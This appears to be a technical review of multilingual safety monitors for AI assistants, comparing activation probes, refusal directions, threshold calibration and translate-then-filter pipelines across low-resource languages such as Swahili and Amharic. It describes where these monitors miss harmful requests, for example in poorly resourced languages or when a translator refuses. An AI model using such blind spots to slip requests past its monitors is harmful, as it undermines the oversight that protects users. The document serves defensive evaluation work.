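The monitor needs relatively few features. On Llama 3.2 1B, 571 of the 32,706 features gave an average F1 of 84.0 out of 100, and 4,214 features gave 85.8. Across seven benchmarks that were entirely or mostly in English, SIREN averaged between 85.6 and 86.7, depending on which of four models it used. Guard models built from the same four models averaged between 70.7 and 83.4. SIREN had the advantage of training on examples from all seven benchmarks, but it also did better on a separate test of reasoning traces that it had not seen in training.

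Jiao and colleagues attribute an improvement of about 8 points to combining layers, because the best single-layer probe reached only about 79. However, the single-layer probes were linear and SIREN's final classifier was not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra layers. They also don't report results by language. SIREN picks features that help detect harm, including some from early layers, which tend to represent vocabulary and grammar. Those features might help in English but be useless in Swahili. The U-Score would help avoid this problem.

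### OMNIGUARD's results in other languages

Verma and colleagues tested OMNIGUARD on 13 text benchmarks. Six are non-English or multilingual, and OMNIGUARD's accuracy on these averaged 86.36%. PolyGuard came second with 83.19%, and AegisGuard Defensive, the stricter version of an NVIDIA guard model, came third with 80.62%. The other seven are English benchmarks that the researchers translated into the remaining 72 languages. OMNIGUARD averaged 84.85% on these translations, compared with 80.28% for AegisGuard Defensive and 66.07% for PolyGuard.

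Part of OMNIGUARD's advantage could come from training on more languages, since PolyGuard's training data cover only 17. To make the comparison fairer, Verma and colleagues trained PolyGuard further on the same 37 languages as OMNIGUARD and tested both on the other 36. OMNIGUARD averaged 81.88% and PolyGuard 75.13%. OMNIGUARD's average was only about 3 points below its average across all 73 languages, which is good evidence that its classifier uses something that languages share.

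Many of the 36 test languages have close relatives among the 37 training languages. The classifier trained on Bosnian before being tested on Serbian and Croatian, on Indonesian before Malay, and on Swedish before Danish and Norwegian. Basque, which has no known living relatives, is a harder test, but the average doesn't show how well OMNIGUARD did on it. Twelve of the 36 are cipher languages, so the average doesn't measure performance on natural languages alone.

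OMNIGUARD was generally more accurate in languages that Llama understood better. Verma and colleagues measured understanding by asking Llama whether sentences expressed positive or negative feelings. In some languages, though, OMNIGUARD detected harm fairly accurately even when Llama did little better than chance on this test. Llama's representations might still roughly indicate harm when they lose most of a request's meaning. Or OMNIGUARD might flag text that Llama doesn't understand, which would raise its accuracy on any benchmark made up mostly of harmful requests.

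### How large is OMNIGUARD's lead?

*MULTIGUARD* (Verma, Hines et al., 2025), the conference version of the paper, states that OMNIGUARD improves accuracy by 11.57% over the strongest alternative in a multilingual setting. The scores on the 13 benchmarks show where that number comes from.

| Benchmark | Contents | OMNIGUARD | PolyGuard | AegisGuard Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | harmful only | 93.83 | 82.00 | 79.71 |
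| XSafety | harmful only | 93.64 | 96.41 | 90.77 |
| RTP-LX | harmful only | 94.55 | 83.86 | 92.17 |
| Aya Red Teaming | harmful only | 94.31 | 90.34 | 89.78 |
| Thai toxicity | mixed | 68.70 | 70.46 | 63.34 |
| Ukrainian toxicity | mixed | 73.10 | 76.07 | 67.95 |
| HarmBench | harmful only | 89.13 | 66.22 | 88.53 |
| Forbidden Questions | harmful only | 89.57 | 56.05 | 76.67 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | harmful only | 89.62 | 62.53 | 87.64 |
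| SaladBench | harmful only | 87.30 | 54.88 | 78.27 |
| Jigsaw toxicity | mixed | 76.68 | 78.34 | 71.38 |
| Toxic Text | mixed | 75.07 | 76.52 | 68.72 |
| AdvBench | harmful only | 86.59 | 67.96 | 90.77 |
| Sum | | 1,112.09 | 961.64 | 1,045.70 |
| Average (sum / 13) | | 85.55 | 73.97 | 80.44 |

(PolyGuard's Thai score is the value implied by its average on the first six benchmarks.)

The reported 11.57-point gain is OMNIGUARD's lead over PolyGuard (85.55 versus 73.97, subtracted before rounding). PolyGuard is the strongest alternative on the first six benchmarks, but AegisGuard Defensive is the strongest across all 13. OMNIGUARD leads AegisGuard Defensive by 5.11 points (85.55 versus 80.44), less than half the reported gain.

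The "contents" column is inferred from the scores of another guard model in the comparison, the Llama version of the HarmBench classifier, which flagged almost nothing. A monitor that never flags anything is right only about the harmless examples, so its accuracy equals their share of the benchmark. The HarmBench classifier scored between 0% and 0.22% on nine benchmarks, so those must consist almost entirely of harmful examples. It scored between 39% and 50% on the other four.

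On the nine harmful-only benchmarks, accuracy is the detection rate, so false alarms don't lower it. A monitor that flagged every text would score 100% on these benchmarks and about 53% on the four mixed ones, for an overall average of about 85.6%, the same as OMNIGUARD's. OMNIGUARD averages 73.4% on the mixed benchmarks, so it does not flag everything, but the overall average alone doesn't show this.

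PolyGuard scores higher than OMNIGUARD on all four mixed benchmarks, averaging 75.3%. Even after the additional training, PolyGuard scored about a point higher on Jigsaw and Toxic Text when both monitors were tested on unfamiliar languages. However, these benchmarks contain tweets, comments and other toxic text, and recognizing an insult is a different task from recognizing a request for help with fraud. None of the 13 benchmarks tests whether a monitor can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

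Accuracy on the mixed benchmarks also doesn't show the false positive rate. About half of the texts in Toxic Text are harmful, so OMNIGUARD's accuracy of 75% means its detection rate is about 50 percentage points higher than its false positive rate. It could catch 90% of the harmful texts and wrongly flag 40% of the harmless ones, or catch 60% and wrongly flag 10%.

Cipher languages account for much of the lead over PolyGuard, which does very badly on them. Verma and colleagues report results separately for different groups of languages, so readers can exclude the ciphers from the seven translated benchmarks.

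| Languages | OMNIGUARD | PolyGuard | AegisGuard Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 88.25 | 94.47 | 88.14 |
| Low-resource | 85.56 | 79.22 | 76.26 |
| All 53 natural languages | 86.22 | 82.96 | 79.17 |

The guard models' figures in the last row are based on an assumed split of 13 high-resource and 40 low-resource languages, which reproduces OMNIGUARD's published average of 86.22%. The same split reproduces the guard models' published averages for all 73 languages, but it gives OMNIGUARD 82.6% instead of the 84.85% in the main results. If the lower figure is correct, OMNIGUARD's lead over AegisGuard Defensive on the 13 benchmarks shrinks further, to 3.9 points.

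Without the ciphers, OMNIGUARD's lead over PolyGuard on the translated benchmarks falls from 18.8 points to 3.3. PolyGuard is 6.2 points better in high-resource languages, while OMNIGUARD is 6.3 points better in low-resource ones. Five of the seven translated benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so part of OMNIGUARD's advantage in low-resource languages could come from flagging more requests overall, including harmless ones.

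## Does the model's sense of harm survive in low-resource languages?

An internal monitor trained mostly on English can catch a fraudulent request in Swahili only if harmful requests change the model's activations in much the same way in both languages. Results from 2025 and 2026 conflict on whether they do. For one model, Qwen2.5 7B, published results in Swahili range from almost perfect separation of harmful and harmless requests to none. Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers measured and which requests they used.

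### Refusing a request and recognizing harm

Research on refusal produced early evidence of a signal shared across languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages, and named the collection PolyRefuse. For each language they computed a refusal direction, which runs from a model's average activation on harmless requests to its average activation on harmful requests that it tends to refuse. These directions were roughly parallel across languages. Changing a model's activations along the English direction also changed refusals in the other languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai had the same effect.

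Yoruba fitted the pattern least well. Three models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention, and strengthening the refusal direction helped less than in other languages. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, in which a model already refuses reliably.

This makes the finding less useful for monitoring than it sounds, because an operator most needs a monitor for the requests the model doesn't refuse. Models also represent harmfulness and refusal separately, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A model's activations can mark a request as harmful even when the model answers it.

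Wang and colleagues also measured how clearly harmful and harmless requests form separate groups. They used the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 1 means clear separation and a score near 0 means overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, English scored 0.50, Yoruba 0.32 and German 0.22, which suggests weaker separation outside English. Clearer separation did not guarantee more refusals, since the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba but only 3.5% in German.

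Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the tests on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Belarusian behaved much like English. Its refusal direction was close to the English one and influenced refusals in the other languages, though only weakly in Bashkir. The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, with a cosine of about −0.01. Ivanova concludes that neither Bashkir nor Tajik yields a direction that reliably affects refusals in any language, including its own. (The Tajik direction did have a considerable effect in Belarusian, according to Ivanova's own figures.)

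Having too few examples may be part of the reason. Before computing a direction, Wang and colleagues dropped the harmful requests that the model tended not to refuse. If Ivanova did the same, only about 20 or 30 of the 260 harmful training requests would have remained in Bashkir and Tajik, too few for a stable average.

Strengthening the English direction still reduced compliance in both languages, to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. So in a language where the model rarely refuses, a direction taken from a better-resourced language may work better than one computed in that language. The best layer may also differ between languages. Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30, but the Bashkir direction matched it best around layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik one around layers 20 to 25. A monitor that reads only one layer could miss a signal present in another.

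### Harmful requests that score too low

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto looked for the models' representation of harmfulness itself. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The true gap may be larger, because the automatic judge tended to count more answers as refusals than human judges did in the low-resource languages.

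A refusal doesn't always mean the model recognized harm. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones.

Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all 23. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the weakest results were far above chance. In several languages the AUROC was high but the refusal rate was low, so the models answered harmful requests that their activations distinguished from harmless ones. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages, so a threshold suited to English could miss them.

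An example with invented scores shows how a monitor can have an excellent AUROC and a useless threshold.

| Language | Scores of five harmful requests | Scores of five harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90, 84, 80, 76, 70 | 30, 24, 20, 16, 10 |
| Swahili | 30, 26, 22, 18, 4 | 7, 3, 1, 0, −1 |

In English, the harmful requests score 80 on average and the harmless ones 20, so an operator might set the threshold at 50, halfway between them. This threshold classifies all ten English requests correctly. In Swahili, the harmful request scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, which gives an AUROC of 0.96. Yet at a threshold of 50 the monitor flags none of the Swahili requests, so its detection rate is zero.

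Two labelled examples are enough to fix it. If the operator learns that the Swahili request scoring 22 is harmful and the one scoring 3 is harmless, they can set the threshold halfway between them, at 12.5, which catches four of the five harmful requests with no false alarms.

Aziz and colleagues similarly found that one or two examples of each kind in the target language often improved F1, especially for Qwen and Llama, whose thresholds from high-resource languages worked poorly in the new ones. With so few examples, recalibrating the threshold on the shared direction usually worked better than computing a new direction for the language. That makes sense because recalibrating requires estimating only one number, while a new direction in Qwen2.5 7B requires estimating 3,584.

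They also built a classifier that combines ten directions from the high-resource languages. With calibration sets ranging from no examples to 64 of each kind, its average F1 was 0.895 for Gemma, 0.815 for Qwen and 0.720 for Llama. The Llama result is poor, because a monitor that flagged every request would have scored 0.70 on the test set, which contained 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests per language.

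With 32 examples of each kind, the classifier flagged 90.6% of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages for Gemma, 84.5% for Qwen and 67.9% for Llama. The best single result for internal monitoring is Qwen in Amharic, where the model refused only 4.4% of harmful requests but the classifier flagged 83.6%. The classifier must have flagged at least 82% of the harmful requests that Qwen answered, even if it flagged every one that Qwen refused.

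Whether an operator needs examples in every language seems to depend on the model. When Aziz and colleagues added examples from one low-resource language and tested on another, F1 for Gemma averaged 0.908, compared with 0.912 when the languages matched. For Qwen it fell from 0.843 to 0.792, and for Llama from 0.804 to 0.628, which is below the score for flagging everything. An operator might therefore calibrate a Gemma monitor in Swahili and use it in Khmer, but a Llama monitor would need Khmer examples.

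The researchers then used the classifier to adjust the models' activations to make them refuse more of the requests it flagged. This raised refusals of harmful requests in low-resource languages from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. In two thirds of the cases where Qwen still answered a harmful request, the classifier had flagged the request but the adjustment had not made Qwen refuse it. A monitor that blocks flagged requests would avoid those failures.

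Most of these results come from machine-translated requests, but Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on MultiJail, which native speakers translated, and IndoSafety, which contains requests that native speakers wrote or edited for Indonesian and related languages. The best Gemma classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless requests that pass) of 93.3% on MultiJail and 90.2% on IndoSafety, compared with 76.5% and 71.3% for Llama. Privacy leaks and misleading information were among the hardest harms to detect. The harmless requests still came from the original collection of everyday instructions, so these tests don't show how the classifiers would treat harmless local requests about sensitive subjects.

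### How many examples does a threshold need?

An operator who sets one threshold for all languages can meet a target on average while missing it badly in particular languages. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Navya, 2026) showed this with classifiers that sort African news by topic and tweets by sentiment. These classifiers face the same calibration problem as safety monitors.

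Vangala and Navya's system lists every label whose estimated probability passes a cutoff. If exactly one label passes, the system assigns it, and otherwise it sends the text to a person. They chose the cutoff so that the list would include the correct label 90% of the time. With a single cutoff for news articles in 16 languages, the list included the correct label 90.2% of the time overall, but 86.8% in Swahili and 77.5% in Somali. A separate cutoff for each language brought all 16 to between 89.1% and 91.0% without retraining. However, people had to review more articles in languages where the classifier was weak. In Somali, the share they had to check rose from 9.5% to 42.9%.

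Results were worst in languages absent from the training data. With the shared cutoff, the system still labelled 16.8% of Tigrinya tweets without human review, and only 37.6% of those labels were correct, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three sentiments. With a cutoff set for Tigrinya, the system sent 95.0% of the tweets to a person. Calibration can stop a classifier from acting on confident guesses, though it can't improve the classifier's ability to interpret the language.

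Twenty labelled examples per language were enough to meet the target on average, but results varied between draws of examples, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. With 200 examples, this fell to about 2 points. Vangala and Navya recommend 100 to 200 examples per language, and these must resemble the texts the system will handle. When they calibrated on one official portion of the tweets and tested on another, the figure for Moroccan Arabic dropped to 79.8%.

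An operator needs many more than 32 harmless requests to confirm that a safety monitor's false positive rate is as low as the 0.1% that *Constitutional Classifiers++* aims for. With only 32, the operator cannot reliably tell that rate from 5%. Even 1,000 harmless requests without a false alarm would show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%.

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so an operator could set the monitor's threshold to flag one in a thousand ordinary Swahili requests without labelling any of them. Measuring how many harmful requests the monitor catches at that threshold would still require labelled harmful examples, preferably written by Swahili speakers.

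### How much of the English signal is left?

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Its test questions came from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of English questions that a responsible model should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations of these questions, then rewrote them in more natural local language. In the localized version of the Swahili question about a fake bank account, for example, *feki*, a colloquial word borrowed from English, replaces *bandia*.

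Llama 3.1 8B replied to both versions that it could not open bank accounts. Oppong and colleagues count this as showing concern for safety, but the reply would be just as reasonable for the harmless question about opening an ordinary account, so it doesn't show on its own whether the model noticed the word "fake".

To look inside the models, they compared the gap between harmful and harmless requests in each language with the gap in English:

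signal retained = 100 × (θ_English · θ_language) / (θ_English · θ_English)

Here θ is the difference-of-means direction in each language. The result is the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests in a language, measured along the English direction, as a percentage of the gap in English. In the invented example above, the averages are 60 points apart in English and 18 in Swahili, so Swahili retains 30% of the signal. A negative result means harmless requests score higher on average than harmful ones.

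The table gives the results for the corrected translations at layer 16.

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%, and half of the results were negative. Localization changed the figures by at most about 3 percentage points. If these numbers reflect how the models represent harm, an English difference-of-means probe would be nearly useless in most of these cases, and changing its threshold would not help.

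A probe can work even when the percentage is low, because the percentage doesn't measure how widely the scores are spread. The invented Swahili requests retain only 30% of the English gap, but their AUROC is 0.96 because the scores within each group are close together.

A more serious problem is that Oppong and colleagues took the harmless requests from a different collection for each language: a set of safety prompts in English, a corpus of translated sentences in Twi, and general instructions in Hausa and Swahili. Each θ therefore reflects how two collections differ as well as how harmful requests differ from harmless ones. The collections can differ in length, topic and style, and these differences need not point the same way in English and Twi. Using translations of the same harmless requests in every language would have removed most of this effect.

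The choice of harmless requests may also explain why localization appeared to matter so little. The researchers computed the directions for the literal and localized requests by subtracting the same harmless average, which makes the two directions more alike. Their cosine similarity was at least 0.95 in every case.

Oppong and colleagues also applied a logistic probe trained on English. In Mistral, it gave harmful Swahili requests fairly high scores, although the retained signal for Swahili was −7.4%. Those scores would help a monitor only if harmless Swahili requests scored lower. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational and note that splitting words into many tokens, especially in Amharic, may have distorted the activations.

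### What happens with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones?

Using everyday instructions as the harmless examples makes a test easy, because a probe can tell a recipe from a request for help with fraud by topic alone. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda compared an easy test with a harder one in English and nine other languages. The easy test paired harmful requests from AdvBench with everyday instructions from Alpaca. The hard test used XSTest, whose harmless prompts are worded similarly to its harmful ones. In English, prompt length alone separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.69 in the easy test and 0.53 in the hard one.

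For each test, Balani and Panda trained a probe only on the English requests and applied it unchanged to machine translations. They used Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model. The last column of the table shows an estimate of how many harmful requests the Qwen probe would catch in the hard test if the operator allowed it to flag 5% of the harmless ones. The estimate assumes that the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width.

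| Language | Easy test, Qwen (AUROC) | Hard test, Qwen (AUROC) | Hard test, Aya (AUROC) | Estimated detection rate, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 99% |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 97% |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 95% |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 90% |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 82% |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 | 80% |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 | 67% |
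| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 | 31% |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 | 30% |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 | 8% |

The probe worked almost perfectly in every language tested on the easy test. On the hard test, it remained good in high-resource languages but became unreliable in Telugu and Swahili, and it did little better than guessing in Amharic, where the interval for Qwen (0.496 to 0.601) includes chance.

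Recalibration cannot fix this kind of failure. Suppose the harmless Swahili requests in the invented example were hard negatives that scored 28, 20, 16, 12 and 2. The AUROC would be 0.68, and a threshold low enough to catch four of the five harmful requests would also flag at least two of the five harmless ones. The people wrongly flagged would include bank customers asking how to spot a fake account and fraud victims asking for help.

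Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself gets weaker in low-resource languages. Their comparison is imperfect because the easy and hard tests differ in more than their harmless requests. The harmful requests come from AdvBench in the easy test and XSTest in the hard one. The probes also read different layers, because the researchers chose the layer that worked best in English for each test. In Qwen, this was layer 13 of 28 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one. A late layer might work well in English but transfer badly to Swahili. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because results were similar in Aya, where the hard-test layer was less deep, at 20 of 32. Whatever their cause, the low scores on the hard test are still a problem for a monitor.

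### Is the problem translation or tokenization?

Poor translations could make harmful and harmless requests hard to tell apart even if the model understood the language perfectly. Balani and Panda translated the hard-test requests back into English with the same program and measured how closely the characters matched the originals, on a scale where 100 is identical. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar scores (68.6, 67.7 and 67.6), but Qwen's AUROC fell between the two tests by 0.208 in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Across the nine languages, those with fewer resources tended to have larger drops even after adjusting for translation scores, with a partial correlation of 0.70 in Qwen and 0.71 in Aya.

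Translation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but an average score can hide important mistakes. In XSTest, as in the bank account example, one word can decide whether a request is harmful, and losing that word in translation would barely change the overall match. Zhang and colleagues found several such errors in their translated requests. Native speakers checked the translations for Oppong and colleagues, but nobody who knew the languages checked those for Balani and Panda.

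Tokenization is harder to separate from the amount of text available. For every English word in the hard test, Qwen needed 1.07 tokens in Mandarin, 5.16 in Amharic and 8.19 in Telugu. Languages that needed more tokens generally lost more AUROC. Once Balani and Panda adjusted for token counts as well as translation, the link between resources and the loss in Qwen fell from 0.70 to 0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. Neither was the separate link between token counts and the loss. Hindi needed 5.34 tokens per English word, slightly more than Amharic, but lost only 0.069 AUROC, which suggests that a high token count is not enough on its own to cause a large loss. Nine languages are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

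### Why do the studies disagree?

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, trained probes within each language, which helps to distinguish a missing harm signal from one that an English probe cannot detect. They used harmful requests and harmless rewrites of the same structure and length. With plain translations, the AUROC was at least 0.85 in better-resourced languages and in a group that included Swahili, but in late layers it approached chance in Yoruba and Zulu.

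| Study | Languages behind the probe or direction | Layer | Harmless requests | Result in low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Ten high-resource languages | 10, 15 or 20, depending on the model | Everyday instructions, translated | AUROC mostly above 0.85 |
| Oppong and colleagues | English | 16 | A different collection from the English one | Under 10% of the English signal, except Swahili in Llama |
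| Balani and Panda, easy test | English | 13 (Qwen) or 3 (Aya) | Everyday instructions, translated | AUROC 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Balani and Panda, hard test | English | 23 (Qwen) or 20 (Aya) | Prompts worded like harmful ones, translated | AUROC 0.55 to 0.80 |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Each language separately | All layers | Rewrites of the harmful requests, translated | AUROC at least 0.85 in Swahili, near chance in Yoruba and Zulu in late layers |

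The sharpest conflict is between the results of Oppong and colleagues and those of Balani and Panda's easy test. Both studies applied an English signal to Swahili requests in Qwen2.5 7B, at layers 16 and 13 respectively. Balani and Panda obtained an AUROC of 0.991. Oppong and colleagues found that harmless requests scored slightly higher on average than harmful ones, which would normally put the AUROC at or below 0.5. The three-layer difference seems unlikely to explain this gap. The mismatched collections of harmless requests are a more plausible cause, although the harmful requests and the type of probe also differed. The under-10% figure is therefore weak evidence that the models have lost the signal.

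Aziz and colleagues conflict much less with Balani and Panda, whose easy test reproduces their result, but the two groups disagree about what it means. A high AUROC for separating harmful requests from everyday instructions shows that the model's activations differ between the two. In a low-resource language, that difference could roughly reflect the topic, such as crime or violence, rather than what the person wants. Even a rough signal would let a recalibrated monitor pass recipes and greetings while flagging many requests for help with fraud, and the Amharic result for Qwen suggests that it can catch requests the model fails to refuse. But the monitor would also flag many legitimate questions about fraud.

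The results of Ifebi and colleagues leave open the possibility that a probe trained in Swahili would do better than an English-trained one, since it might use information the other misses. But their harmless rewrites often replace the harmful phrase with a plainly benign one, which makes them easier to recognize than XSTest prompts. A better experiment would keep the harmful requests and the layer fixed, change only the harmless requests, and compare an English-trained probe with a Swahili-trained one. If only the Swahili-trained probe passed the hard test, labelled Swahili data would solve the problem. If both failed at every layer, the model would not represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests in a form that a linear probe can use, and the operator would need a different kind of monitor.

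## What does translating first gain, and what does it lose?

Translate-then-filter uses an English classifier to judge the translated text, so it does not depend on how well the assistant's model represents the original language. Labelled examples are plentiful in English, but translation errors are the method's main weakness.

### Where the pipeline can fail

The pipeline has four steps, and each can add its own error. The table follows the Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account through each step.

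| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the language | The system recognizes Swahili | It takes a short or mixed message for another language, or for English, and skips the translation |
| Translate | The word "fake" survives | The translator drops or softens the word, invents something else, or refuses to translate |
| Classify | The English classifier gives a high score | The classifier misses the request, perhaps because translated English differs from the English in its training data |
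| Decide | The score passes the threshold | The operator set the threshold on ordinary English, and translations score lower |

If a failure at any step lets a harmful request through, the detection rate is the product of the steps' success rates. Suppose language identification works 98% of the time, translation 90%, and the classifier at its set threshold 95%. The pipeline then catches 84% of harmful requests (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95). Even a perfect English classifier would raise this only to 88%.

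### Translating requests or translating training data

Developers can also use translation earlier, by translating labelled English examples and training a multilingual classifier on the results. Verma and colleagues did this for OMNIGUARD, as do the makers of many guard models. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier for 100 languages whose training data covered only 13 of them, all high-resource. Its developers grouped similar languages and translated the data into one or two from each group.

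A translation error at run time directly affects the decision about a request, whereas an error in training data produces one bad example among many good ones, and developers can check a sample before they train. Run-time translation also adds a fee and a delay to every request, but it lets an operator add a language or switch to a better translator without retraining the classifier.

### Meta's comparison of 27 pipelines

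The most detailed evidence on run-time translation comes from Meta's *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025). It tested 27 pipelines for detecting toxic (abusive, insulting or hateful) comments in 17 languages. People wrote and labelled all the comments. The pipelines used five translators, eight small classifiers and a language model as a judge. Four of the translators were language models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of that Llama model trained further on translation. The fifth, NLLB, is a dedicated translation system.

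The table gives the AUROC of the best pipeline of each kind. Purpose-trained classifiers were trained on data from the same collection as the test comments, while off-the-shelf classifiers were trained on other data.

| Language | Web documents (millions) | Off-the-shelf classifier | Purpose-trained classifier | Translation, then English classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 605.5 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
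| German | 427.7 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 405.6 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| French | 332.6 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Italian | 219.1 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | 189.9 | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 88.8 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Arabic (Levantine) | 57.8 | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Ukrainian | 47.6 | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Thai | 35.9 | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 20.6 | 0.46 | – | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 13.6 | 0.44 | – | 0.44 |
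| Tamil | 5.5 | 0.42 | – | 0.44 |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | 0.38 | – | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Kannada | 2.3 | 0.42 | – | 0.45 |
| Amharic | 0.3 | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Translation beat the off-the-shelf classifiers in 13 of 16 languages and the purpose-trained ones in three of seven (German, Turkish and Amharic). Bell and colleagues therefore recommend it as a strong first choice for operators who have no labelled data of their own, especially where translation is good.

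The comparison favours translation in one respect, because the researchers picked the best pipeline for each language after seeing the results. Five translators and four classifiers that support English give 20 combinations, while Thai and Turkish each had only one off-the-shelf classifier. The best of 20 attempts can beat a single attempt by luck, and an operator without labelled data cannot tell which combination is best. When Bell and colleagues used the same multilingual classifier with and without translation, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages, though they again picked the best translator for each language.

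A bigger problem is that both AUROCs are below 0.5 in all six languages from Hindi to Kannada in the table, so harmless comments tended to score higher than toxic ones. These are the best pipelines, so the others did no better. Bad translation alone should push an AUROC towards 0.5 rather than below it. Five of the six languages come from a single dataset, and reversed labels would produce this pattern, though there may be another explanation. Translation's wins in Tamil, Malayalam, Telugu and Kannada are therefore not good evidence for translating first. Without these six languages, translation wins in nine of the remaining ten, but all ten have plenty of text on the web.

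The same problem affects the study's finding that translation helps more in languages with more text and better translators. The six doubtful languages have less text than any of the others except Amharic, so they may account for much of the trend. Amharic has the least text of all and the highest score with translation. If the trend is real, translation would help operators least in the languages where other monitors are weakest.

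Toxic comments also differ from harmful requests in their wording. Insults often rely on slang, which translators handle badly, whereas a request for help with a fake bank account uses ordinary words. Translation might therefore work better for requests than for comments, but the pipeline would need an English classifier trained on requests, which this study did not test.

### Why a judge can benefit from translation

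Bell and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge the comments itself. In six of seven low-resource languages, it judged English translations more accurately than the originals. A small English classifier did better than Llama on the same translations, also in six of the seven languages.

Llama also made the translations, so they added no knowledge that the judge lacked. Translating first probably helps by splitting a hard task into two easier ones. To judge a Kannada comment directly, the model has to understand Kannada and decide whether the comment is toxic in one step, and its training probably included few examples of that. Translation is a more common task, and once the comment is in English, the judge can use what it learned from English examples. The small classifier has a further advantage because it was trained on many labelled English comments, while the judge received only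 instructions.

This explanation is plausible, but the result needs repeating with other data. If the seven low-resource languages are those with the least text, they include the six languages with the suspicious scores.

Newer and larger judges may also have less to gain from translation. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards, which check each action an AI agent proposes before it goes ahead. They translated only the user's instruction, into five languages. Some verdicts changed even when only the spacing in the instruction did, so they subtracted this effect. In nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation changed an average of 1.5% of verdicts in French and 4.4% in Amharic. The error rates of the most advanced guards moved by about one percentage point at most.

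That stability doesn't prove that advanced guards understand Amharic. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only one tested in Amharic, and it gave exactly the same verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the user's request. It could evidently judge these actions from the rest of the record, which was in English. A monitor that screens requests has no such record to use.

### When the translator refuses

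Language models sometimes refuse to translate toxic text. If the pipeline passes the refusal to the English classifier in place of a translation, the classifier receives only a harmless sentence, and the harmful request gets through.

Bell and colleagues found such refusals when they used the standard version of Llama 3.1 8B. Further training on translation reduced the refusal rate in every language. Human annotators checked a sample of texts that an automatic detector had marked as refused and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. All the refusals the detector reported in Thai and German were real, but only 70% of those in Ukrainian and 40% of those in Arabic were. The extra training raised the AUROC in 11 of 17 languages, mostly well-resourced ones, and sometimes lowered it in low-resource ones.

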